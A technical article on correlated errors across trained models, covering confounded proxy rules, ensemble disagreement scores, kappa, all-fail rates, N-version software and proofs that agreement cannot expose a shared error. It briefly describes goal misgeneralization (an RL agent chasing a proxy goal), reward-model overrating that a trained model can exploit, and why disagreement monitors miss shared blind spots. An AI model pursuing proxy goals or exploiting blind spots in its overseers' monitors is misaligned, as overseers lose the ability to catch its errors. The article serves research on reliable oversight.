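# Correlated errors across trained models and the blind spot of shared wrong rules

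## Shared errors and how they are measured

Correlated errors are mistakes that several machine-learning models make on the same inputs. They matter most where engineers compare models to decide when to trust an answer. If the models give different answers, at least one of them is wrong and a person can step in. If they all give the same answer, engineers usually infer that it is probably right, but this inference fails when every model has learned the same wrong rule, because they then give the same wrong answer, often with high confidence.

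In a hypothetical example, ten image classifiers learn to tell whether a photograph contains a cow. In the training photographs, every cow stands on grass, and no photograph without a cow shows any grass. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the photographs in a different order, but all ten learn the rule "grass means cow". Shown a cow on a beach, each outputs "not a cow" with 97% confidence. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) documents this mistake in one commercial classifier. It labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but for a cow on a beach it returned confident labels for the scene and none for the cow.

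The designers want the classifiers to label each photograph by the animal in it, which is the intended rule. "Grass means cow" is a proxy rule, a different rule that fits the training data as well or nearly as well. Once all ten classifiers have learned it, it is a shared wrong rule. Here the two rules give the same answer on every training photograph. This is called complete confounding, and it is the hardest case because nothing in the training labels favours one rule over the other. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses a similar example, with cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that goes by the animal and one that goes by the background both reach perfect accuracy, even on fresh photographs from the same source. A single labelled photograph of a cow in the desert is enough to show which rule is correct. Such a label is an external anchor, meaning information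 about the right answer that does not come from the models under comparison.

Confounding also occurs in data that nobody designed to mislead. Lee and colleagues cite a chest X-ray dataset in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in place. A classifier could score well by detecting the drain, but it then did worse on the patients who mattered most, those not yet treated.

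In reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act by maximizing a numerical reward, the corresponding failure is goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term for an agent that earns low reward in a changed environment because it appears to be capably pursuing something other than the reward it trained on. One of their agents, in a video game called CoinRun, learned to run to the right-hand end of the level, where the coin had always been, and mostly ignored the coin once the researchers moved it. Its competent movement made the failure harder to notice than walking into walls would have been. Langosco and colleagues also report that the behaviour was consistent across several random seeds (the numbers that set a run's initial weights and data order), which suggests that comparing retrained copies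 of the agent would have revealed little.

### The assumption that spurious correlations cancel

An ensemble is a group of models for the same task whose outputs an engineer compares or combines. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, described what became the standard method for neural networks. They trained several networks of the same architecture, five by default, and averaged the predicted probabilities. The networks differed only in their random initial weights and the order of the data. Training each network on its own random resample of the data, an older way to make members differ, worsened performance in their tests; a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples. They therefore trained every network on the whole training set, including any confounding in it. The ensemble's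 predictions were more uncertain on examples from classes absent from training, and engineers rely on this behaviour when they treat disagreement as a warning.

The usual disagreement score compares two entropies, entropy being a measure of how undecided a prediction is (zero for complete certainty, one bit for an even split between two classes). For $M$ members with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average prediction $\bar{p}$, the score is

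$$D = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes ensembles scored this way as the estimator of model uncertainty that the field uses in practice. If five of the ten cow classifiers had learned the intended rule and gave the beach photograph a 97% probability of containing a cow, while the other five gave it 3%, the average would be 50% and the score 0.81 bits, close to the maximum. When all ten give it 3%, the two terms are equal and the score is zero. Adding members that make the same prediction does not raise the score. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) proves, for a modified version of the score, that identical predictions yield zero uncertainty whatever the size of the ensemble. The problem also affects networks that predict continuous quantities. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks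 that replace computationally intensive engineering simulations, warns that members with highly correlated solutions produce narrow uncertainty estimates even if their shared prediction is inaccurate.

Disagreement can therefore expose a wrong rule only if some members have learned a different one. Many ensemble methods assume that this happens. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for models that face conditions unlike their training data, states the assumption explicitly to justify using ensembles as baselines. It argues that each member may rely on spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in training but have nothing to do with the task. However, "the models will have different spurious correlations", so combining the models partly cancels the effects. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) builds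 on the similar idea that different irrelevant features cause different errors when the data change, so an ensemble lowers the risk of failure.

The weather task in *Shifts* modestly supports this reasoning. Malinin and colleagues trained ten models from different seeds to predict air temperature, using data from tropical, dry and mild climates. Averaging the ten reduced the root-mean-square error from 1.60 to 1.52 degrees Celsius on further data from those climates, and from 2.60 to 2.37 degrees on snowy and polar climates. The larger gain in unfamiliar climates is what one would expect if some of the models' mistakes cancel. Still, the ensemble's error was 0.85 degrees higher there than in the familiar climates, so most of the added error remained after averaging over seeds. Part of that remainder may only mean that polar weather is harder to forecast, and one cannot tell from these figures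 how much comes from a shared wrong rule.

Lee and colleagues take the opposite view. Ordinary training tends to settle on the most salient features rather than exploring alternatives, and they argue that this simplicity bias persists in an ensemble because each member is still biased towards simple functions. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. The true rule is an exclusive-or, which depends on a combination of inputs, but a simpler, spurious linear feature also tracks the label. The spurious feature inevitably dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. If the easier feature dominates in this way, training with a new seed makes no important difference.

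The two positions are partly compatible. Where the data offer several proxies that are about equally easy to learn (grass and fences, say), different members may learn different proxies by chance, and their errors will differ. Where one proxy is much easier to learn than everything else, chance has little effect on which one they learn. The remaining dispute is over how often real training data contain such a dominant proxy, which has to be measured.

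### Counting errors that coincide

Suppose two models each classify the same 100 inputs, each gets 90 right, and 8 of each model's 10 errors fall on the same inputs.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A right** | 88 | 2 |
| **Model A wrong** | 2 | 8 |

The simplest measure is the observed overlap, the share of inputs on which the models are both right or both wrong. Here it is (88 + 8) / 100 = 0.96. Two accurate models will overlap a great deal even if their errors are independent. Independent models with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both right with probability $p_1 p_2$ and both wrong with probability $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. If both are 90% accurate, the overlap expected by chance is therefore 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. It is 0.50 at 50% accuracy and 0.98 at 99%. Because observed overlap rises with accuracy, a survey that reports only this measure will make better models look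 more alike whether or not they share any mistakes.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure that they call error consistency, an adaptation of Cohen's kappa from the social sciences:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

$c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed overlap and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the overlap expected by chance. In the example, kappa is (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.78. The two models both fail on eight inputs in a hundred, whereas independent models with 90% accuracy would both fail on about one. A kappa of 0 means that the errors coincide as often as chance predicts, 1 means that they coincide completely, and a negative value means that the models tend to err on different inputs. Geirhos and colleagues used kappa to compare image classifiers with people, and found that convolutional networks with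 quite different designs were remarkably consistent with one another.

Kappa estimates are unstable when two models are both nearly perfect, because there are few errors to compare. Geirhos and colleagues simulated independent observers to see how large a kappa chance alone can produce in a given number of trials. Kappa can also mislead when the models differ in accuracy. Suppose that one model is 90% accurate and the other 60%, and that the weaker model fails on every input the stronger one gets wrong. The weaker model then never corrects the stronger one, yet kappa is only 0.29, because the weaker model makes many errors that the stronger one does not make. A low kappa between models of unequal accuracy therefore does not guarantee that one can serve as a check on the other.

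Another limitation is that similar errors are, as Geirhos and colleagues stress, necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, while the chance formula treats them all as equally hard. Suppose that 80 of the 100 inputs are easy and the other 20 are blurred photographs, each of which a freshly trained model has an even chance of getting wrong. Two models with no rule in common will each be about 90% accurate, and on average they will both fail on five inputs, which gives a kappa of 0.44. An input's failure probability is the chance that a model freshly trained by a given recipe gets it wrong. For the blurred photographs this is one half, so two models will give different answers on about ten of the twenty, and the chance that all members of a ten-model ensemble fail on any one of them is about one in a thousand. For the cow on the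 beach it is close to one, so ten models fail together about as reliably as two. The all-fail rate (beta), which is the share of inputs that every model in a group gets wrong, is therefore a better measure of the blind spot than any average over pairs.

Kappa also counts two different wrong answers as a match, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. This makes no difference in a yes-or-no task, where there is only one way to be wrong. But in a ten-way multiple-choice test, the two models in the worked example might give different wrong answers on all eight questions they both get wrong. A monitor that compared the answers would detect every one of these errors, yet kappa would still be 0.78. Kappa also leaves out the models' confidence. Goel and colleagues give the example of two models assigning probabilities of 0.49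 and 0.51 to the same option, so that their labels differ although their predictions are almost identical. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, keeps the correction for chance but uses the output probabilities.

A more direct way to measure matching mistakes is to take only the inputs that both models get wrong and count how often they give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) use this rate for multiple-choice tests in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. If the models gave the same wrong answer in six of the eight shared errors in the example, the rate would be 0.75. The chance level depends on the number of options. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so random errors would match a third of the time. On a test where over 80% of the questions have ten options, Kim and colleagues put the chance level at 0.127.

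This rate doesn't measure how often both models fail, so two models with a single shared error could score a perfect 1. It also treats all wrong answers alike, which Kim and colleagues name as a limitation. Some questions are harder than others, and some wrong answers are closer to the right one, so better models in particular may be more likely to choose them. Two models may choose the same wrong answer because it is plausible, even if their training has no flaw in common.

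For numerical outputs, the usual measure is the correlation between models' residuals, which are the differences between a model's outputs and the true values. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, rated 450 of the pairs by hand, and took the human ratings as the truth. A correlation near zero means that one model's overestimates don't help predict another's, and a correlation near one means that the two models overrate and underrate the same applicants. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the human ratings are subjective, and an unusual rating shifts both models' residuals in the same direction, which raises the correlation. Correlation also subtracts each model's average error, so if two models overrated every applicant by exactly two points, it would not reflect this shared error.

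Residual correlation determines how much a larger ensemble can gain. The error of each member divides into a shared error, common to all members, and a model-specific error, which shrinks as more members enter the average. If $n$ models have errors of equal variance and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their average is only as precise as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent models, the effective number of models. For six models and a correlation of 0.42 this comes to 1.9, and even an unlimited supply of such models would be worth no more than 2.4. The figures are realistic. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.42 between leading language models from different companies when their task was to judge which of two answers was better, and an effective number of 1.88 for a panel of six.

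Disagreement reflects only the errors that models don't share, which limits its use for monitoring. *Wrong Together* (2026) measured this limit in models that simulate human users in different countries and found that the simulators shared 58% of their error variance. Disagreement among them still helped to find bad estimates. When the simulators answered everything, 63.7% of the differences between countries that the study's test could classify as valid or invalid were invalid. After humans took over the 20% of cases with the highest disagreement, the share among the remaining cases was still 54.8%.

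### What each kind of study can establish

A mathematical proof can establish exactly when agreement between models gives information about correctness, but only under assumptions about how the models arose, which real training runs may violate. Training experiments are less general but allow more control. If researchers change only the seed, any difference between the resulting models is due to chance, and many repetitions give an estimate of how likely that training recipe is to produce a model that fails on each input. To learn what a different recipe would produce, researchers have to vary the architecture, objective or data and see which change makes the models' errors differ. They often do this on benchmarks where nobody knows what rule caused a given mistake.

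Planted shortcuts remove this uncertainty. The researcher builds the proxy rule into the data, then tests each model on inputs where the proxy and intended rules give different answers to see which one it learned. These experiments are less realistic, since a planted shortcut is usually simpler and cleaner than anything in ordinary data. Researchers can also use such data to train models to disagree with one another, and so find out whether the intended rule could have been learned. Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents extend the question from single answers to behaviour, where an agent can act competently over many steps in pursuit of a proxy goal. Work on groups of reward models, which score another model's outputs during its training, adds optimization pressure, because the model being trained can drift towards outputs that every reward model overrates.

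Surveys of released models examine the systems that people use, and they include hundreds of models and thousands of questions, a larger scale than any controlled experiment. They are weakest at identifying why models make the same errors. Models from different companies may do so because they share training data or methods, or merely because the questions are hard. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* acknowledges that its experiment does not identify why the strongest judges share so many errors.

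## Formal results on what agreement among models can show

Engineers of safety-critical software encountered shared errors decades before anyone compared neural networks. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and follows the majority. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe two systems that ran a pair of programs and monitored them for disagreement. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if they differed by more than a set threshold, leaving backup procedures to land the aircraft. A Swedish railway system switched its signals to red when its two programs gave different results. Some engineers also proposed testing software by running two versions on very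 large numbers of cases and counting every matching output as correct. All these uses assume that separately written programs fail independently, so that two will almost never fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random test cases and checked the outputs against another program that had already been through several million tests. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. This happened on 1,255 cases, and on two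 of them eight programs failed at once.

The faults behind these failures show how people who never spoke to each other can arrive at the same wrong rule. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the task. More than one programmer handled only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Of two programs with this fault, one failed 231 times and the other 37 times, and the first failed on every case where the second did. The common faults involved programs from both universities, which counts against the idea that students had just picked up the same habits from the same teachers. But a shared misconception did not always produce many shared failures. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program that had it, but made two or more programs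 fail on the same case only eight times.

Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one application, and the programs were short, from 327 to 1,004 lines. Even so, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's review of the field, *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), treats independence as an assumption that research has shown to be untenable.

### The failure probability of an input

A theoretical explanation had appeared the year before Knight and Leveson published their results. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) considered a population of programmers who might have written the program, and defined $\theta(x)$ as the share of that population whose programs would get input $x$ wrong. For neural networks, $\theta(x)$ is the failure probability of an input, with a training recipe in place of the population and a random seed in place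 of the choice of programmer. The model suits networks better than people, because Eckhardt and Lee had to assume that real programming teams are a random sample from a population, whereas an engineer who retrains a network with a new seed does draw at random.

Two models drawn independently from one recipe both fail on a given input $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Writing $E$ for the average over all the inputs that the models will meet, the chance that both fail on a random input is

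$$P(\text{both wrong}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the square of the average error rate, which is what independence would give. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each has a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another, and the two conditions are equally common. Each coin then lands tails half the time, but the probability that both land tails is 0.26 instead of 0.25. The excess arises because both coins always face the same condition, just as two models always face the same input, even though neither coin influences the other.

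A low error rate is no evidence of independence, because correlation depends on how unevenly the errors fall across inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, most inputs cause no failures, a few cause failures in up to 10% of programs, and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with this uneven distribution it takes seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee chose these figures for illustration, since they had no data on real programs. More recently, *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) reports that 21 simple classifiers, tested on 10,000 pictures of clothing, failed together more often than independence predicts, by a median of 57%.

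A majority vote can be wrong more often than a single model. On an input with a failure probability of 0.6, a single model is wrong 60% of the time and a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, and the majority's error rate approaches 100% as the ensemble grows. A very large ensemble fails on every input with a failure probability above one half and on almost no input below it. Its error rate is therefore about equal to the share of inputs above one half, and adding more models does not lower it.

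Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that come from different development methods. In machine learning, these would be different training recipes. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, give the result in a compact form. If recipes A and B have failure probabilities $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$, then

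$$P(\text{both wrong}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

The covariance replaces the variance here, and it can be negative, which a variance cannot. Suppose that recipe A always fails on cows on beaches, which make up a tenth of the inputs, and that recipe B always fails on a different tenth, such as cows seen from behind. The covariance is −0.01 and the two models never fail together, which is better than independence. If recipe B instead always fails on cows on beaches, the covariance is 0.09 and the models fail together on every one of those inputs. Both versions of recipe B are 90% accurate, so an engineer could not use accuracy alone to decide which one to pair with recipe A. Because a covariance cannot exceed the geometric mean of the two variances, Popov and Littlewood describe the one-recipe result as the worst case.

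Popov and Littlewood also point out that some kinds of testing reduce diversity. In back-to-back testing, engineers run the versions against each other and fix the errors that the differences expose. Each version improves, but the remaining errors are increasingly those that all versions share, so later agreement between versions is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems.

### Three recipes with the same accuracy

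The average error rate does not show how far to trust agreement among models. The table compares three training recipes for a yes-or-no task. Models from each recipe get 10% of inputs wrong on average, but their errors are distributed differently.

| Failures of the recipe | Failure probability | Two models both wrong | Two models disagree | Share of agreed answers that are right | Ten models all wrong |
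|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 0.1 on every input | 0.01 | 0.18 | 98.8% | one in ten billion |
| Fixed | 1 on a tenth of inputs, 0 elsewhere | 0.10 | 0 | 90% | 0.10 |
| Mixed | 1 on 5% of inputs, 0.5 on another 10%, 0 elsewhere | 0.075 | 0.05 | 92.1% | 0.050 |

If two models are each 90% accurate and their failures are scattered, they disagree with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and their agreement is strong evidence that they are right. If their failures are fixed, the models are effectively copies of each other, so their agreement adds nothing to the 90% accuracy of a single model. The ten classifiers that had all learned "grass means cow" are an example of fixed failures.

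In the mixed recipe, the 5% of inputs that always cause failure contribute 0.05 to the chance that both models are wrong, and the 10% on which each model independently fails half the time contribute 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. The two models disagree on half of that 10% and on no other inputs. If one model fails on an input, the other also fails with probability 0.75, compared with 0.10 for an input picked at random. Using ten models instead of two raises the share of unanimous answers that are right from 92.1% to 94.4%. Adding more models barely raises it further, because the ensemble is then unanimous and wrong almost only on the inputs that every model fails.

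*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) states that, for two models on a yes-or-no task, the average error exactly equals the chance that both are wrong plus half the chance that they disagree. This holds because exactly one of two differing answers must be wrong. If two models disagree on 5% of inputs, their average error is therefore at least 2.5%. The disagreement rate gives no useful upper limit, since both models may be wrong on any number of the inputs where they agree.

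### Shared error and model-specific error

For numerical outputs, such as the scores that a group of models gives to an essay, the same bookkeeping applies to the shared and model-specific parts of each error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a preprint on language models that act as judges, write the error of model $j$ as $e_j = c + u_j$. Here $c$ is the shared error and $u_j$ is the model-specific error, which varies independently from model to model. The average error of $n$ models keeps the full variance of $c$ but only $1/n$ of the variance of $u$:

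$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{n}.$$

Disagreement, by contrast, is unaffected by the shared error. Measured here as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, it depends only on the differences between scores, and the shared error cancels out of these because it shifts every score by the same amount. The expected disagreement is $\frac{n-1}{n}\mathrm{Var}(u)$, which does not depend on $c$.

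The effective number of models follows from the first formula. Let $\sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \mathrm{Var}(u)$ be the error variance of a single model. The correlation between the errors of any two models is $\rho = \mathrm{Var}(c)/\sigma^2$, since the shared part is all they have in common. Substituting this gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}.$$

An average of $m$ independent models would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting this equal to the variance of the average of $n$ correlated models and solving for $m$ gives $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$. Ten models with an error correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and ten with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 1.2. A hundred models with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to only 1.25, so the extra ninety add about 0.03 of an independent model.

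The variance of the average error and the expected disagreement always add up to $\sigma^2$, the error variance of a single model. Suppose that $\sigma^2$ is 1. With ten models and an error correlation of 0.8, the average has an error variance of 0.82 and the disagreement is 0.18. With a correlation of 0.2, the error variance is 0.28 and the disagreement is 0.72. The second group disagrees four times as much, but its average has about a third of the error variance. An engineer who knew $\sigma^2$ could subtract the disagreement from it to find the error variance of the average, but $\sigma^2$ is unknown on shifted inputs without labels. Small disagreement could therefore mean that all the models are accurate or that they share nearly all of their error.

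### Inputs that every model gets wrong

The effective number of models describes the error of an average over many inputs. A disagreement monitor cannot detect the particular inputs that every model gets wrong in the same way. In a yes-or-no task, the all-fail rate (beta) is exactly the rate of such inputs. With more possible answers, the models will give different wrong answers in some all-fail cases, which the monitor can detect.

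Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that the all-fail rate $\beta$ also limits what a group of models can achieve. Any method that must return one of the models' own answers, such as a majority vote or a router (a program that picks one model to answer each question), has an accuracy of at most $1 - \beta$. When every model is wrong, such a method cannot return a correct answer.

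Researchers more often report the average correlation between pairs of models, but Chen proves that this does not determine the all-fail rate for three or more models. For example, three models might each get 10 of 100 inputs wrong, with every pair having 4 wrong inputs in common. The table shows two arrangements that fit these numbers.

| | Overlaps on the same inputs | Overlaps on different inputs |
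|---|---|---|
| **All three models wrong** | 4 | 0 |
| **Exactly two wrong** | 0 | 12 |
| **Exactly one wrong** | 18 | 6 |
| **None wrong** | 78 | 82 |

Accuracy, kappa and every pairwise correlation are the same in both columns. In a yes-or-no task, a monitor that flags any disagreement would miss 4 failures in the left-hand arrangement and none in the right-hand one. A majority vote does better with the left-hand arrangement, where it gets 4 inputs wrong instead of 12. The better arrangement therefore depends on whether the engineer wants to detect errors or outvote them.

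If a model from a given recipe fails on an input with probability $\theta$, the chance that $n$ such models all fail is $E[\theta^n]$. Comparing pairs measures only $E[\theta^2]$, so two recipes with the same average error and the same pairwise results can differ widely in how often larger ensembles all fail. The mixed recipe above has an average error of 0.10, and two of its models are both wrong with probability 0.075. A recipe with a failure probability of 0.75 on 13.3% of inputs, and zero elsewhere, matches both figures. Yet ten models from the mixed recipe are all wrong on 5.0% of inputs, while ten from the other are all wrong on only 0.75%. As the ensemble grows, the all-fail rate settles at 5% for the mixed recipe and falls to zero for the other, because the other recipe's models are not certain to fail on any input.

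To extend results from pairs of models to larger groups, researchers must assume a particular shape for the joint distribution of errors. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assume that a hidden normally distributed factor, such as the difficulty of a question, affects all models equally. From this they derive the error that remains after combining an unlimited number of models in the best possible way. For models that are 90% accurate, this error is 3.5% if the correlation between the hidden variables behind their errors is 0.5, and 7.6% if the correlation is 0.8. Under their assumption, the remaining error equals the share of inputs with a failure probability above one half, the same floor that Eckhardt and Lee found for majority votes. Chen objects that such a smooth factor leaves out a block of inputs on which all models fail together,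 and reports measuring a higher all-fail rate in released models than the assumption predicts. If Chen is right, estimates built from pairs will tend to understate the size of a blind spot.

### Why scores alone cannot expose a shared error

All the quantities so far require someone to know the right answers. Engineers would like to estimate shared error from the models' outputs alone, and Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. Write the score that model $j$ gives to an answer $a$ as

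$$r_j(a) = q(a) + e_j(a),$$

where $q$ is the true quality of the answer and $e_j$ is the model's error. Now pick any function $h(a)$ that averages zero over the answers, add it to the quality and subtract it from every error:

$$q'(a) = q(a) + h(a), \qquad e'_j(a) = e_j(a) - h(a).$$

The sum $q' + e'_j$ is still $r_j$, so the scores are unchanged, and so is every statistic computed from them, including their average, spread and correlations. But the error shared by all the models has changed by $h$. The scores alone therefore cannot distinguish two situations whose shared errors differ in this way. Requiring $h$ to average zero only keeps the errors centred. A constant error added to every score would be just as undetectable.

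Suppose ten judges all give one essay 8 points and another 4. The essays may deserve those marks. They may also deserve 5 and 7, if all ten judges prefer long essays and so overrate the first by 3 points and underrate the second by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, but in the second the judges have ranked the essays in the wrong order. The same argument applies to classifiers, because any set of predictions is compatible both with a given set of true labels and with those labels reversed for any group of inputs.

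The proof is elementary, but how far its result applies depends on what one assumes. Some older methods estimate accuracy without labels. In 1979, Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate the error rates of several doctors who had examined the same patients, without knowing the true diagnoses. In 2016, Steinhardt and Liang used a related idea to estimate a model's error on unlabelled data unlike its training data. Both methods depend on conditional independence, meaning that, given the right answer, one source's mistakes carry no information about another's.

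With this assumption the calculation is short. Take three yes-or-no classifiers with accuracies $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, each equally accurate whichever answer is right. If classifiers 1 and 2 agree on a share $a_{12}$ of inputs, then

$$2a_{12} - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1).$$

The other two pairs give two more equations, and three equations are enough to find the three accuracies if the classifiers do better than chance. For the recipe with scattered failures, each pair agrees on 82% of inputs and the estimated accuracy is 90%, which is correct. For the mixed recipe, each pair agrees on 95% of inputs and the estimate is 97.4%. For the recipe with fixed failures, each pair agrees on every input and the estimate is 100%. The mixed and fixed recipes are also 90% accurate, so the method overestimates accuracy most when the models share the most errors.

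Using more models can partly expose the problem. If ten models from the mixed recipe were 97.4% accurate with independent errors, they would be unanimous on about 77% of inputs, but they are unanimous on 90%. This discrepancy would show that the assumption is false, but not which unanimous answers are wrong, because the 5% of inputs on which every model fails look the same as inputs on which every model succeeds.

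The remaining option is an external anchor, such as a human label or an exact checker, but Afrin and Shihab warn that an imperfect anchor can add its own error. If the anchor is a model, subtracting its score from every other model's score puts its error into all the results, where it looks exactly like an error the models share. Mathematically, two anchors solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the models' errors, because the anchors' errors cancel in a comparison of the two sets of results. Afrin and Shihab consider this most credible when the anchors work by different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier and a separate model. Two closely related language models would be a poor choice because their errors are probably correlated.

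### When the training data leave both rules open

A training loss scores a model's outputs on the training inputs against the labels. Under complete confounding, the intended rule and the proxy rule give the same outputs on those inputs, so any such loss is the same for both. This also holds for held-out examples from the same source, however many there are. A term that depends on something else, such as a penalty on large weights, can break the tie, but it would favour the rule with the lower penalty, which need not be the intended one. Training models to differ on unlabelled inputs can yield both rules, but choosing between them still requires an anchor.

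Confounding in real data is often not quite complete. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, work out how much a small difference helps when the data contain random noise. Suppose that two candidate rules differ by a typical amount $\varepsilon$ on the training inputs, that the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and that there are $n$ examples. Whatever test one uses to decide which rule produced the data, for at least one of the two rules its chance of being right is at most

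$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $\varepsilon$ is one hundredth of $\sigma$, this limit is 69% with 10,000 examples and 98% with 160,000. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the limit is 50% for any number of examples, no better than tossing a coin. More data of the same kind can thus resolve near-complete confounding in principle, but never complete confounding.

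A learner may not find the right rule even when its training data could distinguish that rule from the alternatives. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on the sine function between −π and π, a range over which a polynomial matches the curve to within about 1% but diverges sharply beyond it. Between π and 3π, the network's average error was 156% of the typical size of the true values, with a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points across three seeds. An identical network given the sine and cosine of the input, instead of the input itself, had an error of 0.3%, although both networks fitted the training range equally well.

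The first network learned neither the sine nor the polynomial, since its curve eventually levelled off. As Aguilar and colleagues note, the experiment had no noise, so the data distinguished the sine from the polynomial. The failure came from the learner's inductive biases, and the three runs had similar errors because they shared those biases.

### How often a run learns the intended rule

Ambiguous data and a biased learner are separate failures that call for different remedies. If the data fit two rules and the learner strongly favors neither, training with new seeds will produce models of both kinds. A recipe that learns each rule half the time will produce ten matching models in only 0.2% of attempts. If the learner nearly always learns the proxy, finding the other rule will usually take many seeds.

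Suppose that 2% of runs learn the intended rule, so that a run fails with probability 0.98 on an input where the two rules differ. The chance that ten runs all miss the intended rule is $0.98^{10}$, or 82%. An engineer needs 149 runs for a 95% chance that at least one learns it, because 149 is the smallest $n$ for which $0.98^n$ is below 0.05. If only one run in a thousand learns the intended rule, the engineer needs 2,995 runs.

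About three of 149 models would be expected to follow the intended rule. They would lose a majority vote and barely change an averaged prediction, so a monitor would have to react to two or three dissenting models. Ordinary difficult inputs also produce dissenters, and the engineer would still need an anchor to decide whether the minority or the majority was right.

The calculation also shows that, at the usual 95% confidence level, ten runs that all follow one rule are still compatible with a recipe that learns a different rule in as many as a quarter of its runs. Agreement among ten seeds is therefore weak evidence that the recipe always produces the same rule, and it is no evidence that this rule is the intended one.

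An ideal Bayesian learner would treat the same data differently. It starts with a probability for each possible rule and multiplies it by how well that rule predicts the data. Two completely confounded rules predict the training labels equally well, so the data leave the ratio of their probabilities where it started:

$$\frac{P(\text{intended} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{proxy} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{intended})}{P(\text{proxy})}.$$

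A learner that began with equal probabilities for the rules would be evenly split about the cow on the beach. Its disagreement score, computed over rules instead of ensemble members, would be 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. But this advantage depends on the starting probabilities. If they favour the proxy by 98 to 2, perhaps because it is simpler, the score is only 0.14 bits and the learner confidently gives the wrong answer.

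Even then, the Bayesian learner gives the intended rule some probability, whereas in 82% of cases a ten-model ensemble with the same odds has no member that learned it. If the rules are exact and the label is reliable, one labelled photograph of a cow on a beach would move all of the Bayesian learner's probability from the proxy to the intended rule. An engineer could use the same photograph to reweight the members of an ensemble, but if all ten had learned the proxy, reweighting would not recover the intended rule.

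## Experiments that change only the random seed

Researchers can estimate how likely a model is to fail on each input by training many models with the same recipe but different seeds. They find probabilities near one half on some inputs and near one on others, sometimes within a single set of models.

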